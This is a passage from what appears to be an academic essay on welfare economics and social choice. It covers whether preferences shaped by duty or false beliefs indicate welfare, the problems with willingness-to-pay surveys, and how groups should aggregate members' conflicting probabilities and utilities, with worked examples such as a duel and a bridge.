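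Harsanyi excluded some true preferences: those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A man may want his neighbour's tree cut down because it blocks his light, or because he knows the neighbour loves it. We need to know his reason to tell whether Harsanyi would count the preference.

The correction doesn't help with Dora. She already has the facts and has thought about them calmly, so working on Christmas Day is both her manifest and her true preference. Harsanyi's separate ranking for ethical preferences doesn't help either, because Dora's duty is to a particular group of colleagues and guides what she does every December. Someone applying his definitions could easily count that duty among her ordinary preferences, and would then record her sacrifice as a benefit to her.

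### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, treat both errors as reasons to reject the idea that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. They criticise a common defence of cost-benefit analysis, the method in which economists add up what people would pay for a policy and compare the total with its cost. The defence assumes that people would pay for what they prefer and are better off when they get it. Hausman and McPherson object that people sometimes prefer what is worse for them because of a false belief, and don't always choose in their own interest.

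They still think economists can use preferences as evidence. If people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences are a reliable guide to what is good for them. Victor meets both conditions in making his request. Fiona is concerned with her own interests but misjudges what will serve them. Dora can judge well what would be good for her, but she doesn't decide whether to work at Christmas on that basis.

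Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that anyone who makes this defence still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence we have. Their reliability probably varies with the choice. Most people know which of two soups they will enjoy, but fewer can tell which of two pensions will leave them better off.

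Other philosophers still tie welfare to preferences, but only to some of them. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three views. Welfare could consist in satisfying a person's actual preferences, their ideal preferences (those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers), or their informed preferences (those they can form from accurate information and considered judgement). He defends the third view, which has weaker requirements than Harsanyi's and allows some informed preferences to be partly inconsistent.

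In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) denies that satisfying a person's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is what makes their life go well. Dora's Christmas shifts support his view. Her preference is informed and consistent, so a theory with only those two requirements would imply that the shifts are good for her. To avoid this, a defender of such a theory would have to add a requirement about motive.

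### What people say they would pay

Economists face this problem when they put a price on things that aren't bought and sold, such as clean air or a wild valley. In one method, contingent valuation, they ask people in a survey how much they would pay to protect something.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thought the method confuses two kinds of answer. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many more expected to visit the resort than the wilderness, but nearly all opposed building it. Sagoff distinguished what the students wanted as consumers from what they judged right as citizens. He argued that a citizen's judgement needs reasons, and that the amount someone would pay doesn't show whether the judgement is correct. A citizen's answer can still come from a value or a duty.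 One student may love the thought of an untouched valley she will never see, while another may think the country is obliged to leave it alone.

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) questioned payment surveys on different grounds in *Valuing public goods*. They telephoned people in the Vancouver area and divided them into three groups. The first group said how much they would pay for a broad set of environmental services, then how much of that should go to preparing for disasters, and then how much of the disaster money should go to rescue equipment and trained staff. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third was asked only about rescue equipment and staff. The table shows the median answers.

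| Where the questions started | Environmental services | Disaster preparedness | Rescue equipment and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $50 | $10 | $1 |
| Disaster preparedness | – | $50 | $16 |
| Rescue equipment and staff | – | – | $25 |

Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, points out that the study shows two different effects. The amount people offer for the same equipment and staff falls from $25 to $1 when they are asked about broader categories first. People also offer as much for disaster preparedness alone as for a whole set of services that includes it.

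Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and a small cause may provide nearly as much satisfaction as a large one. In support, they found that one group's ratings of how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes predicted how much other people would pay for them.

An economist could explain part of the fall to $1 without mentioning morality. Someone who has already pledged money for many services has less left to spend and may think the most urgent needs are covered, but it's harder to see how this could reduce the amount by so much. The equal offers of $50 fit the moral satisfaction explanation better, but the interviewers described the services only briefly, so people asked about disaster preparedness may have had something broader in mind.

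Moral satisfaction is different from duty. A man who pays $25 for the pleasure of having helped gets something he wants, but the survey wrongly records the $25 as the value he puts on rescue equipment. Nunes and Onofri, in *The Economics of Warm Glow*, study this pleasure, which economists call warm glow, and note that critics don't regard such answers as real economic preferences. If the man pays because he thinks he ought to, he may get no pleasure from it.

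*Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* tested whether a sense of obligation affects how much people say they would pay for environmental quality. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of altruism, in which people feel obliged to act when they see that others will suffer and feel partly responsible for preventing it. The model explained people's answers except when the question described the payment as a tax. Perhaps people asked for a contribution think about what they ought to give, while people asked about a tax think about what they would get for it. If so, the wording of a survey can change which motive it measures.

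People may also say they would pay an amount just to express an opinion. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people short headlines about threats to the environment or public health, each with a proposed remedy. Some people said how much they would contribute, while others rated their opinion of the remedy or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The issues ranked in much the same order whichever question people answered. This suggests that people who have no price in mind use dollars as another rating scale, but it doesn't show whether their opinions come from a value, a belief or a duty.

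### An experiment with a shredder

People can be generous in a survey because the answer costs them nothing. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* attributes much of the gap between stated and actual payments to the pleasure people take in thinking well of themselves. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, tried to detect duty by varying the probability that a real decision would have any effect.

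Experimenters in Zurich gave most participants 20 Swiss francs and asked how much of it they would donate to Doctors Without Borders. Each person wrote down an amount and sealed it in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a wheel with 16 numbers to decide whether to open the envelope and carry out the decision, or shred it unread. Some people knew that their envelope had a 15 in 16 chance of being opened, and others knew that the chance was 3 in 16. If the experimenters shredded an envelope, the charity received either nothing or the full sum, depending on which group the person was in.

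Someone who cares only about results should write the same amount whatever the chance that the envelope is opened, because the amount matters only if it is. So should someone who always puts duty first. But a person who weighs duty against results may write different amounts as the chance changes. Suppose a man thinks he ought to give 10 francs. Losing 10 francs is worth −10 to him, and failing in his duty is worth −6 whether or not the envelope is opened. With a 15 in 16 chance, the expected loss from giving is about 9.4, which is more than 6, so he keeps the money. With a 3 in 16 chance, it is about 1.9, which is less than 6, so he gives.

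People donated 25% on average when their decision was likely to take effect and 38% when it was unlikely to. But the evidence from Zurich is limited. The experimenters opened only 71 of the 264 envelopes and shredded the rest without collecting their data. In their main statistical test, the difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

They also ran an online version, in which 902 people could share 50 cents with the Red Cross. The average donation was 18% when the decision was certain to take effect and 27% when the chance was 1 in 100, and the overall trend was significant at the 5% level. But in this version the experimenters could see every decision, even those that had no effect, so some people may have wanted to make a good impression.

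Chen and Schonger tested other explanations. One was that people wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If so, they should have written less at low odds when the charity got the full sum for any shredded envelope, but they wrote more in that case too. Another was that people thought less carefully about a decision that probably wouldn't count, but in the laboratory they spent about as long deciding at low odds as at high odds.

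However, the experiment doesn't fully separate duty from the pleasure of feeling generous. People can feel good about themselves at little expected cost by writing down a large donation that will probably be shredded. Chen and Schonger argue that self-image is a different motive from duty, but either could produce these results. An economist estimating welfare needs to know which motive people acted on, because the pleasure benefits the giver and doing one's duty may not.

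Either motive is a problem for payment surveys. People seem to give more weight to how they ought to act when their answer is less likely to have consequences, and an answer about an imaginary payment has almost none. The amounts they state may therefore be more than they would actually pay.

### Correcting someone's beliefs for them

Separating values from beliefs lets us say that Fiona would be better off knowing her odds, even though she asked not to be told. A doctor could use this as an excuse to tell her anyway, claiming that she truly wants to know. Fumagalli notes that critics such as the economist Robert Sugden think informed-preference views lead to unjustified paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good).

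Claiming that something would be good for Fiona doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on her. The staff can tell her about the trial and ask again. If she still doesn't want to know, they can respect her request while thinking she is making a mistake.

This works when someone can talk to her. A government setting a policy for millions of people can't talk to each of them, so it has to estimate what they would prefer if they knew more. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always such a preference to estimate. They criticise economists who try to find people's real preferences by removing errors from their choices. This approach seems to assume that everyone has an inner rational agent, with settled preferences that mistakes hide. Fumagalli answers that we can specify what makes a preference informed without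 supposing that any such agent exists.

He uses a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel as an illustration. It counts one option as better for a person than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available. If their choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options on a form, the method leaves open which is better for them. The exception is a demonstrable mistake, where the person chose because they believed something about the options that conflicted with the information they had. Fiona's request would be such a mistake if she had misread the results of a conclusive trial, but not if doctors still disagreed about the evidence.

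This answers much of the objection, but it restricts corrections to cases where the facts are clear. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant and how much a person must know. Fumagalli reports that Ben McQuillin and Sugden consider the idea of "complete information" unavoidably value-laden. If the doctor decides that Fiona isn't properly informed until she has met a patient who was glad to know, the doctor's values have affected what counts as Fiona's true preference.

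### Beliefs a person wants to keep

Marta's husband died in an accident. She believes that he died instantly, but a police report may show otherwise. She might say yes if an officer asked whether she wanted to know the truth, but she would say no if he asked whether she wanted to risk losing the belief that her husband felt no pain. She has a preference about her own beliefs, and correcting them could frustrate it.

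Harsanyi's definition can't easily deal with this. To find Marta's true preference, we have to imagine her with all the relevant facts, including those in the report. But the Marta we imagine already knows how her husband died, so she can no longer choose not to know.

The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the informed view avoids this difficulty by asking what a fully informed person would want for themselves as they are now. An informed Marta could read the report and advise that nobody show it to the real Marta. If so, leaving her false belief alone satisfies her informed preference. This accounts for her wish, but the officer still has to guess what she would advise. He could discuss the choice with her in general terms, but she might not want to hear the details that matter most.

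Harsanyi thought people have a duty to accept even very unpleasant truths instead of living in a "fool's paradise". He saw this as a duty of individual morality, whatever its effect on social utility, and he allowed that tact may limit what we tell others. So even if Marta has such a duty, it doesn't follow that the officer should make her read the report. The case is different if her belief affects other people. If she lent her son the car, wrongly believing its brakes were sound, his safety would be a reason to correct her, whatever her own preferences.

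### Words that mix fact and value

Some descriptions are hard to divide into a belief and a value. Suppose Victor says it is cruel to tell patients their odds when they haven't asked. He implies that doing so causes suffering, and he also condemns it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), used the word "cruel" to argue that we can't split such terms into a purely factual part and an added judgement. "Causes suffering" is too broad a definition, because it also covers dentistry. To apply the word correctly to new cases, a person has to understand what people who use it find objectionable.

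If Putnam is right, we can't split Victor's sentence into one entry for what he believes and another for what he values. But we can still ask what would change his mind, without having to define "cruel". He would probably stop calling it cruel to tell the patients the news if he no longer believed the news was distressing. If a colleague convinced him that telling them was kind even though it would distress them, he would have changed an evaluation.

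The tests don't always give clear answers. Victor and a doctor may agree on how upset patients will be, how long the upset will last and what the staff intend, and still disagree about whether telling patients the odds is cruel. Whether that remaining disagreement is about a fact depends on whether there are moral facts, which the tests can't settle. Word choice also matters when writing survey questions, because asking whether staff should "spare patients the odds" suggests a different evaluation from asking whether they should "withhold" them.

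### People who identify with their duties

Grace looks after her elderly father every evening because she thinks a daughter should, and she has given up a choir she loved. When the council offers to send a carer, she refuses. Someone who has learned from Dora's case might discount her refusal and say that she really wants to sing. Grace could reasonably find that insulting, because she regards caring for her father as part of who she is.

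We can avoid the insult by separating what benefits Grace from what she is entitled to decide. Hausman and McPherson's argument is a reason not to treat her refusal as evidence that the arrangement is good for her, but it isn't a reason for the council to override her. The council could record both that she has chosen to care for her father and that this keeps her from the choir, and then offer a carer for one evening a week. Chen and Schonger mention philosophers who base human dignity on the capacity to act from duty. On that view, respecting Grace includes taking her reason seriously, and the council leaves that reason out if it records only that she likes her evenings at home.

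The distinction is less clear if Grace has come to care about the duty for its own sake. We could ask how she would react if her father sincerely told her that she owed him nothing. If Dora's colleagues told her the same, she would be pleased and would go to her sister's for Christmas. If Grace carried on as before and felt hurt by the suggestion, caring for her father would be one of her values as well as a perceived duty, and giving it up might make her worse off even if she got the choir back. But some people are never released from a duty, or don't believe that anyone can release them, and they may not know whether they would be relieved.

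## How should a group decide when its members disagree about facts as well as values?

The council can ask Grace what she wants and why, but when it decides whether to build a bridge, it has to make one choice for all its residents, so it needs a way to combine their preferences. An obvious starting point is the Pareto condition, the rule that a group should prefer an option if every member prefers it. In 1955 Harsanyi showed that this modest rule has strong consequences when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

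He assumed that each member ranks risky options by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

$$U_{\text{group}}(o)=w_1U_1(o)+\dots+w_nU_n(o)+k$$

Here each *w* is the weight of one member, and the constant *k* makes no difference to any decision.

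We can see why with two members. Suppose option A gives them expected utilities of 4 and 0, and option B gives them 0 and 2. If they toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, the toss is worth 2 and 1 to them. A group that maximises expected utility must value the toss halfway between A and B. It must also put the same value on any other option worth 2 and 1 to the members, because they would be indifferent between that option and the toss. The group's value is therefore linear in the members' expected utilities, which means it must be a weighted sum of them.

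The theorem does not determine the weights, and Harsanyi needed slightly stronger conditions to make them positive. Choosing them also involves a judgement about how to compare people. The more serious limitation is that the argument depends on both members thinking the coin is fair.

### Two men who both want a duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show what can happen when people disagree about probabilities. In a simplified version, we can assume that Hugh and Ivo have comparable utilities. Each loses 0.1 by fighting, and then the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Each man thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, so he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.1 = 0.7 and doesn't want to back out, though he could.

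According to the Pareto condition, the two of them as a group should prefer the duel. Yet whoever wins, one man ends up with 0.9 and the other with −1.1, a total of −0.2. If *p* is the probability that Hugh wins, their expected gains are

$$\text{Hugh: }2p-1.1\qquad\qquad\text{Ivo: }0.9-2p$$

Hugh gains from the duel only if *p* is above 0.55, and Ivo only if it is below 0.45, so they could not both want the duel if they agreed about Hugh's chances.

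In 1995 the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved that such disagreements make Harsanyi's approach impossible. Suppose that the group has its own probabilities and utilities, as Savage's theory requires, and that the better shot is sure to win. A bookmaker offers Hugh a private bet that pays him 1 if he is the better shot and costs him 2 if Ivo is. Hugh wants the bet and Ivo isn't affected. Under the strong Pareto condition, a group must prefer what some members prefer if the others are indifferent. So the group must want Hugh to have the bet, which makes sense only if it thinks his chance of being the better shot is above 2/3. The bookmaker then offers Ivo the same bet on himself. By the same reasoning, the group must also think Hugh's chance is below 1/3.

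The weak version of the condition applies only when every member has a strict preference. A group can satisfy it, for example, by adopting Hugh's probabilities and giving Ivo's utility no weight. Mongin (2015) summarises the general result in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. If beliefs and tastes differ enough, the strong version leads to a contradiction and the weak version to some form of dictatorship, in which one member's probabilities or utilities become the group's.

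### Spurious unanimity

Most theorists respond by giving up the Pareto condition. Mongin (1997) offers a reason to do so that doesn't depend on the theorem. Hugh and Ivo both favor the duel because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that people's preference for something isn't in itself a reason for the group to prefer it. The group has to look at the reasons behind the preference, and Hugh's and Ivo's reasons conflict. Their agreement is therefore no argument for the duel, though the duel may still be a good idea.

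Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and habits that it ends a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

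Disagreement about values alone may be less troubling. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In the first, Alice values an apple as much as two bananas and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so they swap. In the second, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3. The two trades have identical equations, much as Ruth and Saul made identical bets. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while Alice and Bob differ only in taste, so neither has to be wrong.

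Mongin doesn't think the problem is limited to beliefs. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and also make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" only the second, but each camp thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin still considers their agreement spurious. He is right that their reasons conflict, and unlike Alice and Bob, they can't each take the part they like. However, at least one of the duellists is badly wrong about his chances, while neither camp here needs to have made a mistake. Both would still want the bridge after hearing everything the other knows.

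### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler suggest keeping the Pareto condition only for options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. The condition would apply if Hugh and Ivo considered settling their quarrel with a coin toss, because both think the coin is fair. It doesn't apply to the duel, because they disagree about the probabilities.

They prove that a group satisfies this restricted condition exactly when both its utility and its probability are weighted sums of the members' utilities and probabilities, respectively, with the probability weights adding up to 1. The result about probability is surprising because the condition applies only to events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone gives an event a probability of 1/2, every member is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if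 it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of 1/2. In Savage's framework, we can divide events as finely as we like and recombine the pieces. This produces enough agreed events, many of them made from pieces on which people disagree, to restrict the group's probabilities for all events.

With equal weights, the group gives Hugh a 50% chance of winning, and the duel has an average utility of −0.1, so the group rejects it. But if Hugh's utility counts twice as much as Ivo's and his opinion three times as much, the group gives him a 70% chance. Hugh's expected utility is then 0.3 and Ivo's is −0.5. The weighted total is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the group now favours the duel. The theorem doesn't rule out such weights. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that nobody can justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, and they don't claim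 to have shown that the men shouldn't fight.

### A belief that both could hold

The restricted 2004 condition doesn't cover many sensible deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose her $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts it at 30%, but he is willing to provide the million in return for half the profit. The condition doesn't apply because the two disagree about the probability. But both would still want the deal if they both believed 90%, or if they both believed 30%, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

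They therefore propose a test called No-Betting Pareto. One option is better than another if everyone it affects prefers it and some single belief would make it better for all of them. Agnes and Barry's deal passes this test, but the duel fails because no probability is both above 0.55 and below 0.45.

The test only detects agreements that depend on people holding different beliefs, so it can miss one that depends on a false belief. Fiona and Victor both want the clinic not to disclose the odds. They would still agree on this if they both thought there was an even chance that hearing the odds shortens a life, so their agreement passes the test. But Fiona would change her answer if she accepted the results of the trial.

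A more technical problem is that the single belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose the duel might move a rich uncle to leave each man a fortune worth 10, whoever wins. Hugh and Ivo are both certain that it won't. But someone who gave this a 10% chance and thought the men were evenly matched would expect each of them to gain 0.9, so the duel now passes. Gilboa and colleagues recognise this difficulty and advise care in listing the possibilities. They are still reluctant to exclude beliefs that nobody holds, because they argue that if at least one of two people must be wrong, both may be.

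Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, would exclude some of them. In his version of the test, the shared belief has to match the members' own probabilities wherever these already agree. Hugh and Ivo agree that the uncle won't pay, so the duel fails again. Qu argues that the usual reason for interfering, that people's beliefs conflict, doesn't apply where they agree. Unlike the original test, which needs only people's utilities, his version also needs information about what they actually believe.

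### Shared values and uncertain beliefs

Some people can't give a single probability. Hugh might say only that his chance is between 60% and 90%. In a standard model, someone like this judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at *every* probability in their range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a result that Eric Danan and co-authors proved about such people in 2016. Under the full Pareto condition, a group can give weight to everyone's utility only if at least one probability falls within every member's range.

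The duel shows why an overlap helps. Both men want it only if Hugh's whole range lies above 0.55 and Ivo's whole range lies below 0.45. If their ranges shared even one probability, at least one of them would hesitate.

Danan and co-authors also proposed a restricted condition for people whose ranges don't overlap. It requires the group to follow a unanimous preference when everyone has the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because Hugh and Ivo want opposite outcomes. But suppose they have to choose a member of their shooting club for a match that both want the club to win. If they both favour Hugh, the club should send him, even if they disagree about how likely he is to win. This condition again makes the group's utility a weighted sum. It also requires every probability that the group considers possible to be a weighted average of probabilities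 its members consider possible.

### What happens when the group learns something

Averaging probabilities can make a group inconsistent over time. Suppose Ivo could win either because he is the better shot or because he has the better pistol.

| | Hugh's probability | Ivo's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh is the better shot and wins | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ivo is the better shot and wins | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
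| Ivo has the better pistol and wins | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

They then learn that the pistols are identical, which rules out the last row. If the group updates its average by Bayes' rule, Hugh's chance rises to 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67. But if the men update first, Hugh's estimate moves to about 0.95 and Ivo's to about 0.18, and their average is only 0.56. So the group's opinion depends on whether it averages before or after hearing the news.

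Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this by combining probabilities geometrically:

$$P_{\text{group}}(s)\;\propto\;\prod_i P_i(s)^{v_i}$$

Here *s* is one of the possibilities and the weights *v* add up to 1. For two people with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This also gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 before the news, but it gives 0.67 afterwards, whether we combine the probabilities before or after updating on the news.

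Dietrich keeps the weighted sum for utilities but combines probabilities by geometric averaging. He proves that this is the only method that lets a group both maximise expected utility and follow Bayes' rule, provided that small changes in members' views don't make the group's views jump and that the group satisfies a minimal Pareto condition. That condition applies only when members agree on every probability. In his version of the duel, one man minds dying a great deal and the other doesn't mind at all. After similar news, the duel is worth −0.19 to the group with ordinary averaging and 0.01 with geometric averaging, so the choice of averaging method reverses the decision.

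A weakness of the geometric method is that its result can depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If Ivo had split his 90% into 10% for being the better shot and 80% for having the better pistol, the group would give Hugh a 53% chance of winning. If nobody had distinguished the two ways Ivo could win, the group would give Hugh 50%. An ordinary average gives Hugh 50% in both cases. Dietrich replies that people often change their probabilities when someone points out a new distinction, so ordinary averages aren't stable in practice either.

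Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, think it is a mistake to use the same theorem to combine people's utilities and their probabilities. Deciding how much each person's utility should count is an ethical problem, while combining their beliefs is a problem about knowledge, for which the right method depends on the circumstances.

Pivato and Tchouante separate values from beliefs by using events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Hugh may expect a hot day tomorrow and Ivo a cold one, but both will think the tenth decimal place of the exact temperature is about equally likely to be odd or even. Their probabilities will usually be even closer for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to options that depend on events like these, in the limit where the remaining disagreement disappears.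 This makes the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, without restricting the group's probabilities. They have a separate condition for beliefs, which a group can accept or reject independently.

### Complementary ignorance

People may agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose Hugh and Ivo can no longer call off their duel and are deciding whether to pay for a surgeon. One pistol in twenty won't fire. Each man has secretly tested his own and found that it doesn't work. Hugh thinks there is a 95% chance that Ivo's works, and therefore a 95% chance that someone will fire a shot. Ivo reasons the same way about Hugh's pistol and reaches the same figure. They agree on the probability and both want the surgeon, so under the 2004 condition the group should hire one, even though neither pistol works.

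Pivato and Tchouante call this complementary ignorance, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. The pistol example is adapted from one of Mongin's, in which two people secretly draw balls from an urn. As in his example, an outsider can discover the truth from the answers alone. A man who hadn't tested his pistol would put the chance of a shot above 99%, and a man who knew his worked would put it at 100%, so if both say 95%, both must have found a fault.

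The average of 95% and 95% is 95%, so ordinary averaging misses the conclusion that neither pistol works. Geometric averaging reaches it if we list all four combinations of working and faulty pistols. Hugh gives zero probability to every combination in which his own pistol works, and Ivo does the same for his. Geometric averaging gives zero to anything that a member with positive weight rules out, so only the combination in which neither works remains. If we list just "someone fires" and "nobody fires", however, it also gives 95%. Because one member's zero is enough to rule something out, anyone with positive weight who is wrongly certain can also impose their error on the group.

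Neither method handles inconclusive evidence well. Suppose Hugh and Ivo both start with even odds that a witness is lying, and each finds independent evidence that raises his probability to 90%. Their combined evidence justifies a probability of almost 99%, but both kinds of average stay at 90%. We could get the higher figure by letting the geometric weights add up to 2, but Dietrich points out that the group would then overrule probabilities that all its members share, which violates even his minimal Pareto condition.

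A simpler remedy is to let people talk first. If Hugh hears that Ivo also says 95%, he can work out that Ivo's pistol is faulty too, and they won't need the surgeon. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge. This is a good reason to share information before combining the answers. But talking may not prevent the original duel, because Hugh already knows that Ivo expects to win, and he may have started with a higher opinion of himself.

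### When nobody is sure

In an election, some people don't vote because they can't decide. Kurata and Nakamura think a group should pay attention to such hesitation, and they examine a rule they call Pareto\*. Under this rule, if no member judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either.

In the duel, this rule conflicts with giving the two men equal weight. Suppose Hugh and Ivo now have the same range, and think Hugh's chance of winning is anywhere from 10% to 90%. Hugh can't say that peace is at least as good as fighting, because he would gain from the duel if his chance were 90%. Ivo can't say it either, because he would gain if Hugh's chance were 10%. By Pareto\*, the group can't say it. Yet the two men's average utility from the duel is −0.1 at every probability in the range, so a group that weights them equally has to prefer peace.

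Kurata and Nakamura prove that this conflict is general if people's tastes are different enough. Under Pareto\*, a group can give weight to several people's utilities only if those people all have the same single probability. Otherwise it can take account of only one person's tastes, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs. They again attribute this to spurious unanimity. Hugh and Ivo both hesitate, but for opposite reasons, each with a different part of the range in mind.

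They therefore limit Pareto\* to cases where people have the same tastes. Suppose a reform is worth 30 to each of two politicians if it succeeds and −70 if it fails, so it needs at least a 70% chance of success. Ann thinks its chance is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as doing nothing. Danan and co-authors' condition would still let the group settle on 80% and go ahead. The limited Pareto\* rules this out. Whichever probabilities are picked from the members' ranges, one for each member, the group's own range must include some weighted average of them. If 60% is picked for Ann and 30% for Bob, the group must consider at least one figure between 30% and 60% possible. This stops a group from ignoring doubts that all its members share, but it may leave the group unable to decide.

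### Is it disrespectful to ignore a unanimous choice?

Hugh and Ivo are adults who have thought about the duel and want to fight. They might reasonably resent an economist who tells them that their agreement doesn't count. But the economist can say this without telling them to stop, just as the staff could think Fiona's request was a mistake and still respect it.

This answer works less well for public decisions, where someone must choose for everyone. If the whole population votes for the bridge, a government that refuses to build it seems to be overruling the people it works for. Mongin replies that the Pareto condition concerns people's preferences, whereas democratic legitimacy rests on their decisions, and that people can vote for something they don't prefer. He doubts that spurious agreement is serious enough to call democratic rule into question. So an elected government might be bound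 to build the bridge, while a foreign organisation asked to pay for it could still demand better reasons.

The economist may also have misread the men. We have assumed that Hugh is 90% sure of winning, but suppose he thinks his chances are even, loves victory and hardly minds defeat. If winning is worth 1.62 to him and losing −0.22, with the fee included, he still expects 0.7, and he would bet on the duel just as before. If Ivo is the same kind of man, they share a belief under which both expect to gain, so the duel passes the No-Betting test. By Baccelli's argument, we can't tell from their choices alone which description is true.

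Dietrich mentions two opposite reactions to this problem. Someone who thinks beliefs are real but hard to observe may become more cautious about every Pareto condition, since any agreement could be spurious without anyone knowing. Someone who thinks statements about beliefs are only statements about choices may return to the full condition, as Yves Sprumont has done. Someone who takes the second view avoids accusing anyone of error, but can't distinguish the men who love victory from the men who overrate themselves, and only the second pair would benefit from learning their real chances. The alternative is to ask the men about their beliefs.

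Asking might also reveal that neither man wants to fight. Hugh may accept only because he thinks honour obliges him to, and Ivo may have made the challenge for the same reason. None of these theorems represents such a duty separately, so they would include it in each man's utility. Mongin's argument about reasons still applies, so it is worth checking whether both men would be relieved if someone released them.

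### Who sets the probability?

If Hugh's and Ivo's utilities count equally, the group doesn't need to know who is likely to win, because the total is −0.2 at any probability. That is unusual. Suppose Hugh's utility counts double. The group's total becomes

$$2(2p-1.1)+(0.9-2p)=2p-1.3$$

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.65. Whoever sets *p* now decides whether the duel is a good idea.

Some welfare economists, whom Mongin calls the ex post school, would combine the members' utilities with the decision-maker's probabilities. Mongin objects that they say little about where those probabilities should come from, beyond the vague advice to use all the relevant information. Averaging the members' own probabilities requires less trust in the decision-maker, but someone still has to set the weights, and equal weights give a guess as much influence as an expert's estimate. Qu thinks that a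 society without better information should accept whatever its members agree on. That condition matters in the case of the faulty pistols, where an outsider who compares the two men's answers has better information than either of them.

Under No-Betting Pareto, nobody has to impose a belief. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator reviewing a large trade between a pension fund and an investment bank. The regulator asks them for a single belief under which neither would lose, but he doesn't have to claim that the belief is true. This seems fair to both sides, and it would stop them from gambling with other people's pensions. But the test only applies to trades that both sides already want. A government that has to choose between two sites for a power station, each with its own supporters, needs an actual probability.

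Pivato and Tchouante's division suggests having experts estimate the probabilities and the public decide what matters and how much. This makes sense when there is evidence that the experts understand the facts better, as with the survival trial. But it gives the experts more power than it seems to. If Hugh's utility counts double, an expert who puts Hugh's chance of winning at 0.66 instead of 0.64 gets the duel approved, possibly without ever saying whether the two men should fight.

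## What does a vote mean when some answer from interest and others from duty?

Most groups hold a vote instead of collecting probabilities and utilities from their members. One resident may vote for the option that would suit her, while her neighbour votes for the option he thinks he has a duty to support, and the count adds the two votes together. *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (Wolff, 1994) describes an election in which the result matches neither what would benefit most people nor what most people think is right.

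Option A is in the interests of 40% of the voters, and option B is in the interests of the other 60%. In both groups, 80% of people believe that B is for the common good and 20% believe that A is. Those who would gain from A vote for their own interests, while those who would gain from B vote for whichever option they believe is for the common good.

| Share of voters | Better off with | Think the common good is | Vote from | Vote for |
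|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | A | B | Interest | A |
| 8% | A | A | Interest | A |
| 12% | B | A | Common good | A |
| 48% | B | B | Common good | B |

A gets all of the 40% and a fifth of the 60%, or 40 + 12 = 52%. So A wins, although it serves a minority and only 20% of the population believe it to be the common good. B would have won by 60 to 40 if everyone had voted from interest, and by 80 to 20 if everyone had voted for the common good.

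### Mixed motives or mistakes?

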